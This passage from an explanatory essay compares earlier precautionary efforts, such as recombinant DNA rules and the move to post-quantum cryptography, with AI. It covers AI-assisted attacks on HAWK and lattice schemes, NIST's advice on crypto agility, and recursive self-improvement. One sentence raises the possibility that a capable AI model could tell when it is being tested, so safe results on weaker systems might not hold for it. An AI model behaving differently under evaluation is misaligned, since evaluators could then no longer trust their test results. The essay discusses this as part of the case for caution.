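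Luck also played a part, because AI might have weakened the new codes instead of the old ones. In July, researchers using Claude had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes. No production system was affected. In November, Anthropic reported a way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of mathematics behind two of the new standards. A group of outside cryptographers assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It is completely impractical at present because it needs far more than 2^1000 operations, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. But the group expects improvements soon, and Anthropic told reporters it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

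CIRG still recommends continuing the move, because a quantum computer could break the old codes with far less effort. It also recommends combining codes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and building systems in which engineers can quickly swap one code for another. At the start of the move, in the final version of its 2016 report (Chen, Jordan and colleagues, 2016), NIST urged agencies to focus on "crypto agility", meaning the ability to make such changes. That advice may remain useful longer than the particular standards, because it did not depend on predicting which code would fail.

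### How far the comparisons go

Anyone who knows how past cases ended can pick the ones that suit their argument. A critic of early action could instead cite the 1976 swine flu campaign, in which the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare paralysing illness. Three cases also can't show how often precaution is worthwhile. Scientists may have written many other worried letters that everyone rightly ignored and no historian has written about.

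The dangers were also easier to examine. Biologists could feed altered bacteria to mice, and cryptographers could attack a code on paper without endangering anyone. Researchers can test today's AI agents, but a safe result on a weaker system may not hold for a much more capable one that can tell when somebody is testing it.

The most important difference from AI is that none of the three technologies could speed up its own development. Grey goo would have multiplied without becoming more intelligent, and engineered bacteria did not design better bacteria. Biologists therefore had four years to test their fears before the NIH first relaxed its rules, and NIST had eight years to find new codes. Recursive self-improvement could make AI change faster than a government can complete this kind of work, which strengthens the case for starting early. AI has already given cryptographers a reason to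 finish in months what they had planned to do in years.
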